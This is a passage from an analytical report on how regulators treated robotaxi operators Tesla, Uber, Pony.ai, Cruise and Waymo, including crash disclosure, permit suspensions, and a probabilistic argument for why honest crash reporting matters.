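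Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary was on Texas's list of authorized operators the day the requirement took effect, according to EVMagz. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that this light registration process produced the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis in the state, almost a year after the service began. Tesla had 42, and Waymo had 577. Texas got Tesla's number by making disclosure a condition of operating, whereas San Francisco had to ask Cruise and Waymo repeatedly for their fleet sizes in 2023.

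### Crash narratives marked confidential

Critics accuse Tesla of hiding crash details, reporting crashes late and misleading its customers. These complaints differ legally. A company may lawfully ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report from the public. Filing a report late can break the Standing General Order even if the full report later becomes public. Misleading customers is unlawful in California even if the company has told regulators everything.

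For most of a year, Tesla marked every narrative in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information, the only reporting company to do so. It withdrew the redactions from all 17 narratives in May 2026, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports. NHTSA had the full text all along, whereas Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its report to the agency.

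Electrek, whose coverage of Tesla is often critical, concluded from the narratives that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. But the narratives also revealed that remote workers had been driving the cars in at least two crashes. Both happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Anyone judging how autonomous the service was would have wanted to know about the remote driving.

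Tesla has continued to publish at least some robotaxi narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard. One rider reportedly sought medical care.

The company has been less open about crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, which human drivers are supposed to supervise. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two occupied Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged before fatal crashes, and that Tesla redacted the explanations. Lambert (2026) makes the wider complaint in the title *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, though "hidden" is fair only as a description of what the public can see.

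Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter to NHTSA's chief counsel, asked the agency to keep the company's answers to questions about late crash reports confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the answers would show competitors how its cars collect and transmit data and how it finds and investigates crashes. It also argued that "nefarious actors" could use the answers to "smear Tesla's brand", and that they contained vehicle identification numbers that might identify people. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought similar treatment for data about eight reported crashes in March 2026, six days after the date of NHTSA's request for the data.

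Tesla has a reasonable legal case. It cited a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that business information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Whether disclosure would make the public safer is not part of that test. Tesla also pointed out that NHTSA has long treated this kind of material as confidential.

Tesla's practical reasons for secrecy are stronger for some documents than for others. A detailed description of its data systems could help a competitor, but it is hard to see how the pothole narrative would. The critics' best reply is that Tesla's rivals published their narratives and stayed in business. NHTSA can remove identification numbers without withholding everything else. Protecting Tesla's brand is a poor reason for secrecy about safety, because the worse the facts are, the more reason Tesla would have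 to hide them.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check the favorable figures Tesla does publish. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) described serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data. The letter also repeated accounts from former Tesla workers who labeled driving videos and said they had seen cars hit a wall and nearly strike children. Those accounts are anecdotes, and workers who review problem footage will see more failures than a typical driver. Full crash narratives would be better evidence for Tesla or its critics.

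On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab is a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval first. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind the certification (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One issue is how much the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls.

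NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. This doesn't show that Tesla withheld anything from NHTSA, but the public cannot tell whether Tesla's reasoning was sound, and the cars were already carrying passengers.

Outsiders have had to rely on what they can film. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner submitted three video links as evidence. NHTSA has recorded no crashes connected with the allegation and has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

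### The inquiry into late crash reports

Tesla's late reports raise a more serious question about candor because they affected what NHTSA knew. In August 2025, the agency opened an inquiry after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes from several months earlier or more. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days under the agency's order. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others one after another (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The inquiry concerned driver-assistance technology (Claims Journal, 2025), so it is evidence about Tesla's reporting in general more than about its robotaxis.

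The deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash, so Tesla could argue that they had not started for any crash its systems failed to flag. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA therefore began its detailed questions by asking when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The agency listed more than 100 reports and also requested a history of system outages since August 2021, an account of possible faults in the cars' communication modules, and confirmation that Tesla had finished searching its older data for unreported crashes.

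Besides asking about delays, NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. *The Independent* had covered the crash in September 2025, and Tesla reportedly blamed it on a drunk driver. Tesla may have had a good reason not to report it, for instance that driver assistance was not engaged at the time. Tesla filed its initial response on the November 21 deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential.

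The public therefore knows that Tesla blamed its data systems but cannot assess the explanation. NHTSA has announced no finding or penalty, and nothing indicates that it has closed the inquiry. A technical failure would be consistent with the batch of reports, which Tesla appears to have filed to catch up after discovering a gap. Such a failure would not show an intent to conceal, but it would still make Tesla's reports less reliable, because a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether there were no crashes or the data system failed.

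### The case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California found that Tesla had misled people in advertising the cars it sells. The DMV's case threatened the company's licenses to manufacture and sell vehicles, not its testing permit.

The California DMV objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that need constant human supervision. From May 2021, Tesla also advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not in December 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, but Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) traces the dispute to 2022.

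Tesla replied that it had "clearly and consistently" told customers to supervise the cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), it also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. The DMV's knowledge is a weak answer to a charge of misleading customers, who learned nothing from it, though it would be a good answer to a charge of deceiving the DMV.

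After a five-day hearing in July 2025, Judge Juliet Cox ruled against Tesla. She wrote that the "Autopilot" name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted by Electrek (2026). She proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days.

On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Steve Gordon, the DMV director who had suspended Cruise, said he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance". Tesla, which had already begun calling the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action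 to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The agency declared "zero tolerance" for misleading advertising that endangers safety, but it suspended neither license.

Tesla complied but did not accept the finding. In a complaint dated February 13, it asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the DMV's order, which it called "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were misled (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). No ruling in that case has come to light. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*). That decision concerned whether customers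 could sue as a group, so it leaves the DMV's finding in place.

The DMV gave Tesla two months to correct its wording but gave Cruise no grace period, in large part because Cruise's cars had a dangerous fault. Cruise had also misled the DMV itself, whereas Tesla's advertisements had misled consumers. The DMV could read those advertisements, and Tesla could cure the violation by changing them. But the DMV needed Cruise's help to learn what Cruise's car had done, and a later correction could not undo the days the DMV had relied on an incomplete account.

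### Whether secrecy cost Tesla permission

Tesla had not asked the California DMV for a robotaxi permit and did not run a driverless service in the state, so the DMV has never had to decide whether to trust it with a driverless permit. Tesla's redactions therefore neither lost it a permit there nor led the DMV to tolerate a driverless service.

When Tesla's service began, Texas had no permit that it could deny the company. It has one now, but the conditions don't include openness with the public. NHTSA doesn't license operators, so Tesla could keep its crash narratives confidential in 2025 and its Cybercab answers confidential in 2026 without risking any permission to operate.

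Nevada is a better test, because Tesla applied there and a regulator voted on the application. On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority unanimously approved paid driverless service by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first year and the others up to 1,000 each, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026). The day before the vote, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported a limit of 10 cars, a 45 mph cap and a ban on airport pickups. That report cannot describe the vote's outcome, but the approval is subject to other conditions, so Tesla's fleet may stay well below 5,000 for some time.

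By then the California finding, the late-report inquiry and the year of redacted narratives were all public, yet Tesla received the largest allowance of the three companies. Withholding information from the public evidently did not disqualify Tesla in Nevada. But the announcement gives no reasons for the vote, and the Authority may have seen everything it wanted from Tesla. Tesla had also released its robotaxi narratives three months earlier.

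If Tesla applies for a driverless permit in California, the DMV can demand its full crash narratives and refuse the permit. But the DMV's rules would not stop Tesla from asking the agency to keep those narratives from everyone else.

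## Uber and Pony.ai: permits lost before the Cruise case

Before it suspended Cruise, the DMV had stopped Uber and Pony.ai from testing self-driving cars. Uber ran cars in San Francisco without a permit in 2016, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Pony.ai, a Chinese startup with a base in Fremont, California, lost one permit after a crash in 2021 and another over its safety drivers in 2022. Regulators did not accuse either company of hiding safety information when they explained these decisions, so the cases show that an operator can lose permission to test for other reasons.

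| Decision | Main reason | What allowed a return |
|---|---|---|
| California revokes the registrations of 16 Uber cars, December 2016 | Defiance: Uber refused to apply for a permit | Uber applied and received a permit in March 2017 |
| Arizona suspends Uber's testing, March 2018 | Performance: a fatal crash | None; Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 |
| California sets conditions for any new Uber permit, March 2018 | Performance: the unresolved Arizona crash | Evidence of changes to Uber's safety program; permit in February 2020 |
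| California suspends Pony.ai's driverless permit, November 2021 | Performance: a single-car crash | Unknown |
| California revokes Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, May 2022 | Poor internal control: drivers with traffic violations | Unknown; Pony.ai held such a permit again by March 2025 |

### Uber's refusal to apply

At a meeting on September 16, 2016, Uber first told the DMV that it was testing in San Francisco, according to a Verge article that TechYes reproduces. Five days later the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, emailed Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's program, that an autonomous vehicle could not drive itself on public streets unless its manufacturer held a permit. Uber did not apply for one, and on December 14 it began offering the public rides in self-driving Volvos with a person behind the wheel.

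Soublet wrote to Uber again that day, telling it to get a permit first (letter reprinted in Etopia News, *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars*, 2016). Two days later, Levandowski publicly refused, arguing that the cars were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot because a driver could take control at any time (*Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling*, 2016). The state Attorney General's office then stepped in on the DMV's behalf. In a December 16 letter, Neri and Tigno (2016) told Uber to remove the cars immediately or face a request for an injunction, and pointed out that 20 other companies had obtained the permit.

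Uber's argument had some merit, because the line between driver assistance and autonomous driving still determines which permits a company needs, as Tesla's later Bay Area service shows. But Uber was promoting its cars as self-driving while maintaining that they were not autonomous. It had also known the DMV's view since September, and it could have parked the cars while it contested that view in court.

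Uber had no testing permit for the DMV to suspend, so on December 21 the agency revoked the registrations of the 16 cars. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) and *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016) both report the formal reason, which was that the DMV had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. The underlying reason was Uber's defiance of the permit requirement, over which the DMV had already asked the Attorney General to act. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reports that Uber could be back on the road in about 72 hours if it got a permit. The DMV would probably not have offered such a quick return if it had thought the cars themselves were dangerous.

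Uber stated its legal position openly, though it may have given the DMV very little notice of the rides. The DMV knew what Uber was doing and stopped it within a week of the launch, so concealment doesn't describe the dispute well. Soublet did tell reporters that the DMV had found out about the program only on December 12, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. That seems to conflict with the September meeting, unless he meant the new passenger service.

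To return, Uber only had to comply with the rule it had rejected. It applied for a permit the following year, with the DMV's help, and had one by March 8, 2017, according to The Verge Today.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

Uber also tested in Arizona, which required neither a permit nor an application for cars with a person inside. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of those cars, traveling at 39 mph, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk.

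The National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its drivers had encountered people doing so.

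About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, both to guard against false alarms and to let the safety driver take over. By then the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off during autonomous driving because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

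That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Streaming records and the tablet's data contradicted her.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

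These failures of internal control limit what even an honest company can disclose. Uber could not have told a regulator how often its drivers looked at their phones, because it rarely checked.

The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. On March 1, 2018, the governor had issued a new order on automated vehicles. It required a written statement that cars with nobody inside met a few basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking whether the statement was true. Uber's cars had a person inside, so the order didn't require a statement for them.

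The NTSB recommended that Arizona review applications before letting companies test, and described California and Pennsylvania as states that already did so. It did not call either state a proven model, because no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules make testing safer. California's annual reports track how often a car's software gives up control, and the NTSB noted the criticism that a company can improve its number by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over.

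Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona on March 26, eight days after the crash. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, quoted in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars*, he called a police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming" and the crash an "unquestionable failure" to make public safety the top priority. The Express Tribune quotes the sentence ordering the suspension, in which Ducey cited the interests of Arizona's people. He was responding to Uber's performance in a single crash whose causes investigators had not yet established.

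The video was also imperfect evidence. The car's front camera showed a dark road, but NTSB investigators who visited at night found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for an attentive driver to see her.

Uber had already stopped testing in every city on March 19, so the suspension took no cars off the road, but it meant Uber could no longer decide for itself when to restart in Arizona. The suspension didn't affect other companies, and the NTSB observed 20 months later that they could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

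### Uber's cooperation and its return to California

After the Tempe crash, Uber let its California permit expire on March 31, 2018, because it did not expect to use public roads in the immediate future, according to a statement that KQED quotes. The state did not suspend the permit over the crash. In a March 27 letter, Soublet wrote that any new application would have to address the investigations into the crash, as The Business Journal (2018) reports, and Governing quotes his warning that the DMV might also require a meeting. Uber therefore had a practical reason to help investigators finish their work before it could return.

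Candor did help Uber with the NTSB, which praised the company's transparency, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S. oversight of self-driving cars falls short, NTSB says* (2019). The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said of Uber's chief executive that "he did not hang up on me". He was apparently comparing Uber with Tesla, which the NTSB had removed from a separate investigation for breaking its rules on releasing information. Tesla denied wrongdoing. Sumwalt's comparison is informal, but it carries some weight because his agency severely criticized Uber's safety culture at the same hearing.

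Uber was therefore candid with investigators about a system it had tested dangerously. Its openness could help prevent another crash, but it came too late to make its tests in Tempe safer. A local prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over the death, whereas federal prosecutors later charged Cruise over what it had left out of a crash report. The prosecutors applied different laws, so the contrast doesn't mean that the Tempe crash was less serious.

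Uber also changed how it tested when it resumed on December 20, 2018. It kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, drove no faster than 25 mph, and put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and its own software no longer held back the brakes in an emergency. It also set up a separate safety department and hired experienced people to lead it.

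Uber ran a simulation in which its newer software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. This result is encouraging, but engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can fix that case without fixing similar ones. The organizational changes may have mattered more, and Sumwalt said Uber had significantly improved its safety culture (Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*).

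Pennsylvania was the first state to approve the new approach. Its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. The state's permit was voluntary, but Uber, which had once refused to seek a compulsory permit, applied for one and got it.

California followed in February 2020 with a permit to test with a safety driver, as SiliconANGLE's *Uber gets CA autonomous vehicle testing permit 2 years after pedestrian killed* (2020) reports. The DMV told Fox Business (*Uber self-driving cars can be tested in California*) that Uber had met all the requirements, and that the agency had considered documents from Uber about changes to the company's safety program and testing protocols.

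The DMV's stated reason for letting Uber back was therefore improved internal control, and its statement doesn't mention Uber's cooperation. The NTSB does not license anyone, as Sumwalt explained in written testimony for the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-618*, so its praise could not secure a permit. But cooperation probably helped indirectly. The NTSB's report, published less than three months earlier, described many of the changes that Uber was asking the DMV to accept, so the DMV could compare Uber's documents with an independent account.

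### Pony.ai's crash and suspension

In May 2021 the DMV allowed Pony.ai to test six cars without safety drivers in Fremont, Milpitas and Irvine, according to OECD's *Pony.ai Receives Permit to Test Fully Driverless Cars in California* (2021). On October 28 one of the company's cars, driving autonomously in Fremont, turned right onto Fremont Boulevard, began changing lanes, and hit the center divider and a traffic sign. Pony.ai described the crash in its report to the DMV, which The Robot Report quotes. The crash injured nobody and involved no other vehicle.

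On November 19 the DMV suspended the driverless testing permit with immediate effect. Its statement, in Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021), cites only the collision. Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) reports that this was the first time the DMV had suspended such a permit and that it was unclear what about the crash had prompted the decision. A likely explanation is that the car had hit a fixed object with no other vehicle involved, so the software was the most obvious possible cause.

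The DMV therefore acted on performance. Pony.ai lost its permit even though it had reported the crash itself, but the DMV might have been harsher if the company had not reported it.

The DMV suspended Pony.ai and Cruise each 22 days after a crash, and it let both companies keep their permits to test with safety drivers. It did not allege any misrepresentation by Pony.ai. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are one more reason not to read the delay in the Cruise case as a reaction to the company's lack of candor.

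Pony.ai found the software fault behind the crash and repaired its cars. In March 2022 it agreed to recall three of them, as The Robot Report notes. There is no sign that the repair or the recall restored its driverless permit, and two months later the company lost its other permit.

### Pony.ai's safety drivers

While reviewing Pony.ai's application to renew its permit to test with safety drivers, the DMV found "numerous violations" on the driving records of the company's working safety drivers. The DMV concluded that Pony.ai had failed to monitor those records, and it revoked the permit in May 2022, according to UPI (2022). The DMV's rules require safety drivers to have clean records. In a statement quoted in TMTPost's *Pony.ai Loses Autonomous Driving Test Permit in California*, the DMV said it acted immediately because safety drivers play a critical role in safe testing.

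Pony.ai answered that the decision concerned three drivers. It had 71 drivers for 41 test cars, so the whole fleet lost its permit because of about 4 percent of its drivers. Pony.ai's answer and the description of the violations as numerous can both be accurate, since three people can commit many violations.

This was a failure of internal control. The DMV didn't claim that the cars had driven badly or that Pony.ai had disguised the records. The company may not have known about the violations, but a company that doesn't check its drivers is hard to rely on even if it never says anything false. The Tempe crash had also shown how much can depend on the safety driver.

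The DMV nevertheless revoked this permit over the driving records, after only suspending the other one over the collision. A rule that drivers must have clean records is easy to apply, whereas deciding whether software is safe takes expertise and data from the company, so the harsher penalty doesn't necessarily mean the DMV considered the records more dangerous. The earlier crash may also have made the DMV less patient, although the DMV didn't mention the crash in its statement.

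Pony.ai eventually regained permission to test with a safety driver. It appears in the California DMV's *autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025), dated March 4, and in the list that the California DMV (2026) dated October 23. Neither list includes the agency's reasons. But the remedy was simple. Pony.ai had to replace the drivers and check records regularly, and the DMV could verify much of that in its own files.

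## What decided the permits, and why safety figures depend on honest reporting

Of the five companies, only Cruise lost permission to drive after a regulator accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The table compares that suspension with the other main decisions. Two of the others concerned only what a company had said, and neither took any cars off the road.

| Company and decision | Trigger | Severity | Disclosure conduct | Stated ground | Sanction | Time to return |
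|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, California, December 2016 | Self-driving cars on the road without a permit | No injury cited | Open about its legal position | Improperly issued registrations | Revocation of 16 registrations | 11 weeks |
| Uber, Arizona, March 2018 | Test car hit a pedestrian | One death | Cooperated with investigators afterward | Public safety | Suspension of testing | Never in Arizona; new California permit 22 months after the old one lapsed |
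| Pony.ai, November 2021 | Car hit a road divider and a sign | No injuries | Reported the crash | The collision | Suspension of driverless testing permit | No return known |
| Pony.ai, May 2022 | Safety drivers' traffic violations | No injury cited | No accusation of hiding the records | Failure to monitor drivers | Revocation of permit to test with safety drivers | Apparently about seven months |
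| Cruise, August 2023 | Blocked streets and a collision with a fire engine | One passenger injured | No accusation of withholding | None; the DMV made a request | Agreed halving of the fleet | None before the October suspension |
| Cruise, DMV, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | Severe injuries | Did not mention the dragging | Performance and misrepresentation | Suspension of both driverless permits | Never |
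| Cruise, CPUC, June 2024 | Incomplete account of the same crash | Severe injuries | Took 15 days to give a full account | Misleading the CPUC | $112,500 penalty | No separate loss of permission |
| Tesla, California DMV, December 2025 | Advertising for driver assistance | No injury cited | Misled consumers | Misleading advertising | License suspensions that never took effect | No loss of permission |
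| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No injuries | No accusation of withholding | Imminent hazard | Ban on driverless freeway driving | Not yet, as of early December 2026 |

Seven of these nine decisions limited a company's driving. Five followed bad driving, and two followed breaches of rules about permits and safety drivers. Only the October 2023 suspension also involved an accusation of misleading the regulator. The outcomes therefore correlate much more closely with driving and rule-breaking than with candor.

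### Testing the case for candor

If candor decided the permits, an operator should be able to lose its permit for a lack of candor alone, honesty should help an operator keep its permit when its cars fail, and dishonest operators should stay off the road longer than honest ones.

California's rules let the DMV suspend a permit for misrepresentation alone, but it did not do so in any of these cases. Koopman comes closest to arguing otherwise, writing that the Cruise suspension was arguably more a response to the DMV's feeling duped than to the facts of the crash. The officials were angry, but they also knew that the cars had a dangerous fault.

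The two decisions that concerned only companies' statements are weak evidence that regulators would not suspend a permit over statements alone. The CPUC fined a company whose driverless cars the DMV had already stopped, and the DMV could read Tesla's advertisements for itself. Neither case shows what the DMV would do to an operator that hid a serious failure and then fixed it.

Honesty did not protect Pony.ai, which lost its driverless permit over a crash it had reported itself. It had corrected the faulty code immediately, according to a California State Assembly paper, and NHTSA later accepted the repair as sufficient. Honesty seems to have protected Waymo better, but only for a time. California let it expand in August 2026 after its fleet's sixth recall, over construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. When similar failures returned,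 the DMV barred its cars from freeways.

Candor can't explain why Pony.ai received a harsher sanction than Waymo, because regulators accused neither of hiding anything. Pony.ai lost all its driverless testing over one crash, while Waymo lost only its freeway access after 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the incidents that led to the sanctions. By 2026, the DMV had gained the power to restrict part of a service, and stopping Waymo entirely would have affected far more people than stopping Pony.ai. Pony.ai had ten cars registered under its driverless permit, according to South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*, and Waymo had more than 4,000 in its fleet.

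How long a company went without a permit didn't track its candor either. Uber openly defied the DMV in 2016 and had a permit 11 weeks later. The wait also set Uber back less than it might have, because it had moved the 16 cars to Arizona and started a pilot program in Tempe, as Fortune (2017) reported. After the fatal crash there in 2018, investigators praised Uber's transparency, but it did not get a new California permit until 2020. Pony.ai apparently regained its permit to test with safety drivers at the end of 2022, although the Assembly paper's chronology is confused.

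What the company had to fix better explains how long it stayed away. Applying for a permit or replacing three drivers takes less time than showing that software is safe. The companies also chose some of these dates themselves. Uber let its California permit lapse, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business before Cruise had regained its permits, so nobody knows how long the DMV would have kept Cruise out.

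Cruise's lack of candor probably made the DMV's response in October 2023 harsher. It doesn't explain which companies lost permission, or for how long.

### Why the comparison can't settle the question

Nine decisions about five companies are too few to separate the effect of candor from the effects of other differences between the cases. The injuries ranged from none to a death, and the rules changed in 2026. Politics may have mattered too, since San Francisco's agencies had campaigned against robotaxis for months before the Cruise crash, and Cruise heard through the Governor's Office that the DMV was angry.

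Waymo also had a stronger driving record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to the police. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise because only Waymo published enough mileage. They judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes to be possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 18 to 19 percent for other companies. That could mean Cruise had worse crashes, or that it reported fewer minor ones.

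The table's disclosure column can include only omissions that somebody discovered, and adding more cases would not solve this. An operator that successfully hid a serious failure would appear there as a company nobody had accused of anything, and its safety figures would look better too.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose serious events happen at a rate of *r* per mile, an operator's cars drive *M* miles, and the operator reports a share *q* of the events. The regulator will receive *rqM* reports on average. If there is one serious event per million miles, the cars drive 5 million miles, and the operator reports half the events, the regulator can expect 2.5 reports of about five events.

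If the regulator receives no reports at all, it can still calculate how high the rate might be. Assuming the events are independent, the chance of receiving no reports is e^(−*rqM*), which falls to 5 percent when *rqM* is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore:

*r* ≈ 3 / (*qM*)

If an operator drives 5 million miles without reporting a serious event, the upper bound on its serious event rate is 0.6 per million miles, assuming it reports every event. If it reports only half, the bound doubles to 1.2. These figures are illustrative, but in general an operator that reports half its serious events needs twice as many miles without a report to support the same bound as one that reports them all.

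The regulator can't tell from the reports alone what share of its events an operator reports. An operator that has one event per million miles and reports every one will file as many reports, on average, as an operator that has two per million and reports half. Driving more miles doesn't help, because both operators' reports grow at the same pace. The regulator needs either outside evidence or a reason to believe the operator.

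This is why candor matters even to a regulator that cares only about performance, as the DMV recognized in its order against Cruise.

The value of *q* also depends on what counts as an event. A count of reported crashes would have included the one in Cruise's first report to NHTSA, even though the report left out the dragging, so a company can report every crash and still have a low *q* for the behavior that most needs fixing.

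### What one discovered omission reveals

A discovered omission gives the regulator some evidence about *q*. Suppose that 90 percent of operators omit 1 percent of their serious events and the other 10 percent omit half. The regulator doesn't know which kind of operator it is dealing with. It investigates one serious event and finds that the operator left it out.

If the regulator did this with 1,000 operators, the 900 careful ones would produce 9 omissions, and the other 100, which omit half their serious events, would produce 50. Finding an omission therefore raises the chance that the operator is one of those 100 from 10 percent to about 85 percent (50 of 59). The regulator should now expect the operator to omit more than 40 percent of its serious events, up from about 6 percent.

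A confirmed report has a much smaller effect. If the regulator checks one event and finds that the operator reported it, the chance that the operator omits half its events falls only from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

The 85 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If careful operators omitted 10 percent of serious events through honest mistakes, one omission would raise the chance that an operator omits half its events to only about 36 percent. The number of events the regulator has checked matters even more. If it had checked ten and found one omission, the chance would fall from 85 percent to about 1 percent, because an operator that omits half its events would very rarely report nine out of ten.

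A regulator that finds an omission should therefore check other events before drawing a conclusion about the operator. After the dragging, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four, none involving a severe injury. This is some evidence that Cruise had not routinely hidden serious harm, but it would be stronger if someone else had done the review.

The example also treats omissions as random. A company that wants to hide something will hide the events that would hurt it most, so how it reports minor crashes may reveal little about how it would report a severe one.

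### How much operators leave out

No known study estimates *q* for robotaxis, but the research shows why it is hard to estimate and why operators can unintentionally leave out serious crashes.

Outsiders often don't know *M* either. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require mileage, so researchers have had to rely on whatever crash rates companies choose to publish, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that crash counts without mileage don't separate how well a system drives from how much it drives. In 2026, NHTSA considered requiring total mileage and decided against it. The agency says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates.

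It also declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies, so its crash data will still exclude events like Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

Even the crashes that companies report take a lot of work to interpret. Teoh and his colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and they excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not a crash, not on a public road or happened under manual control. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged that 22 percent were possibly serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some narratives completely.

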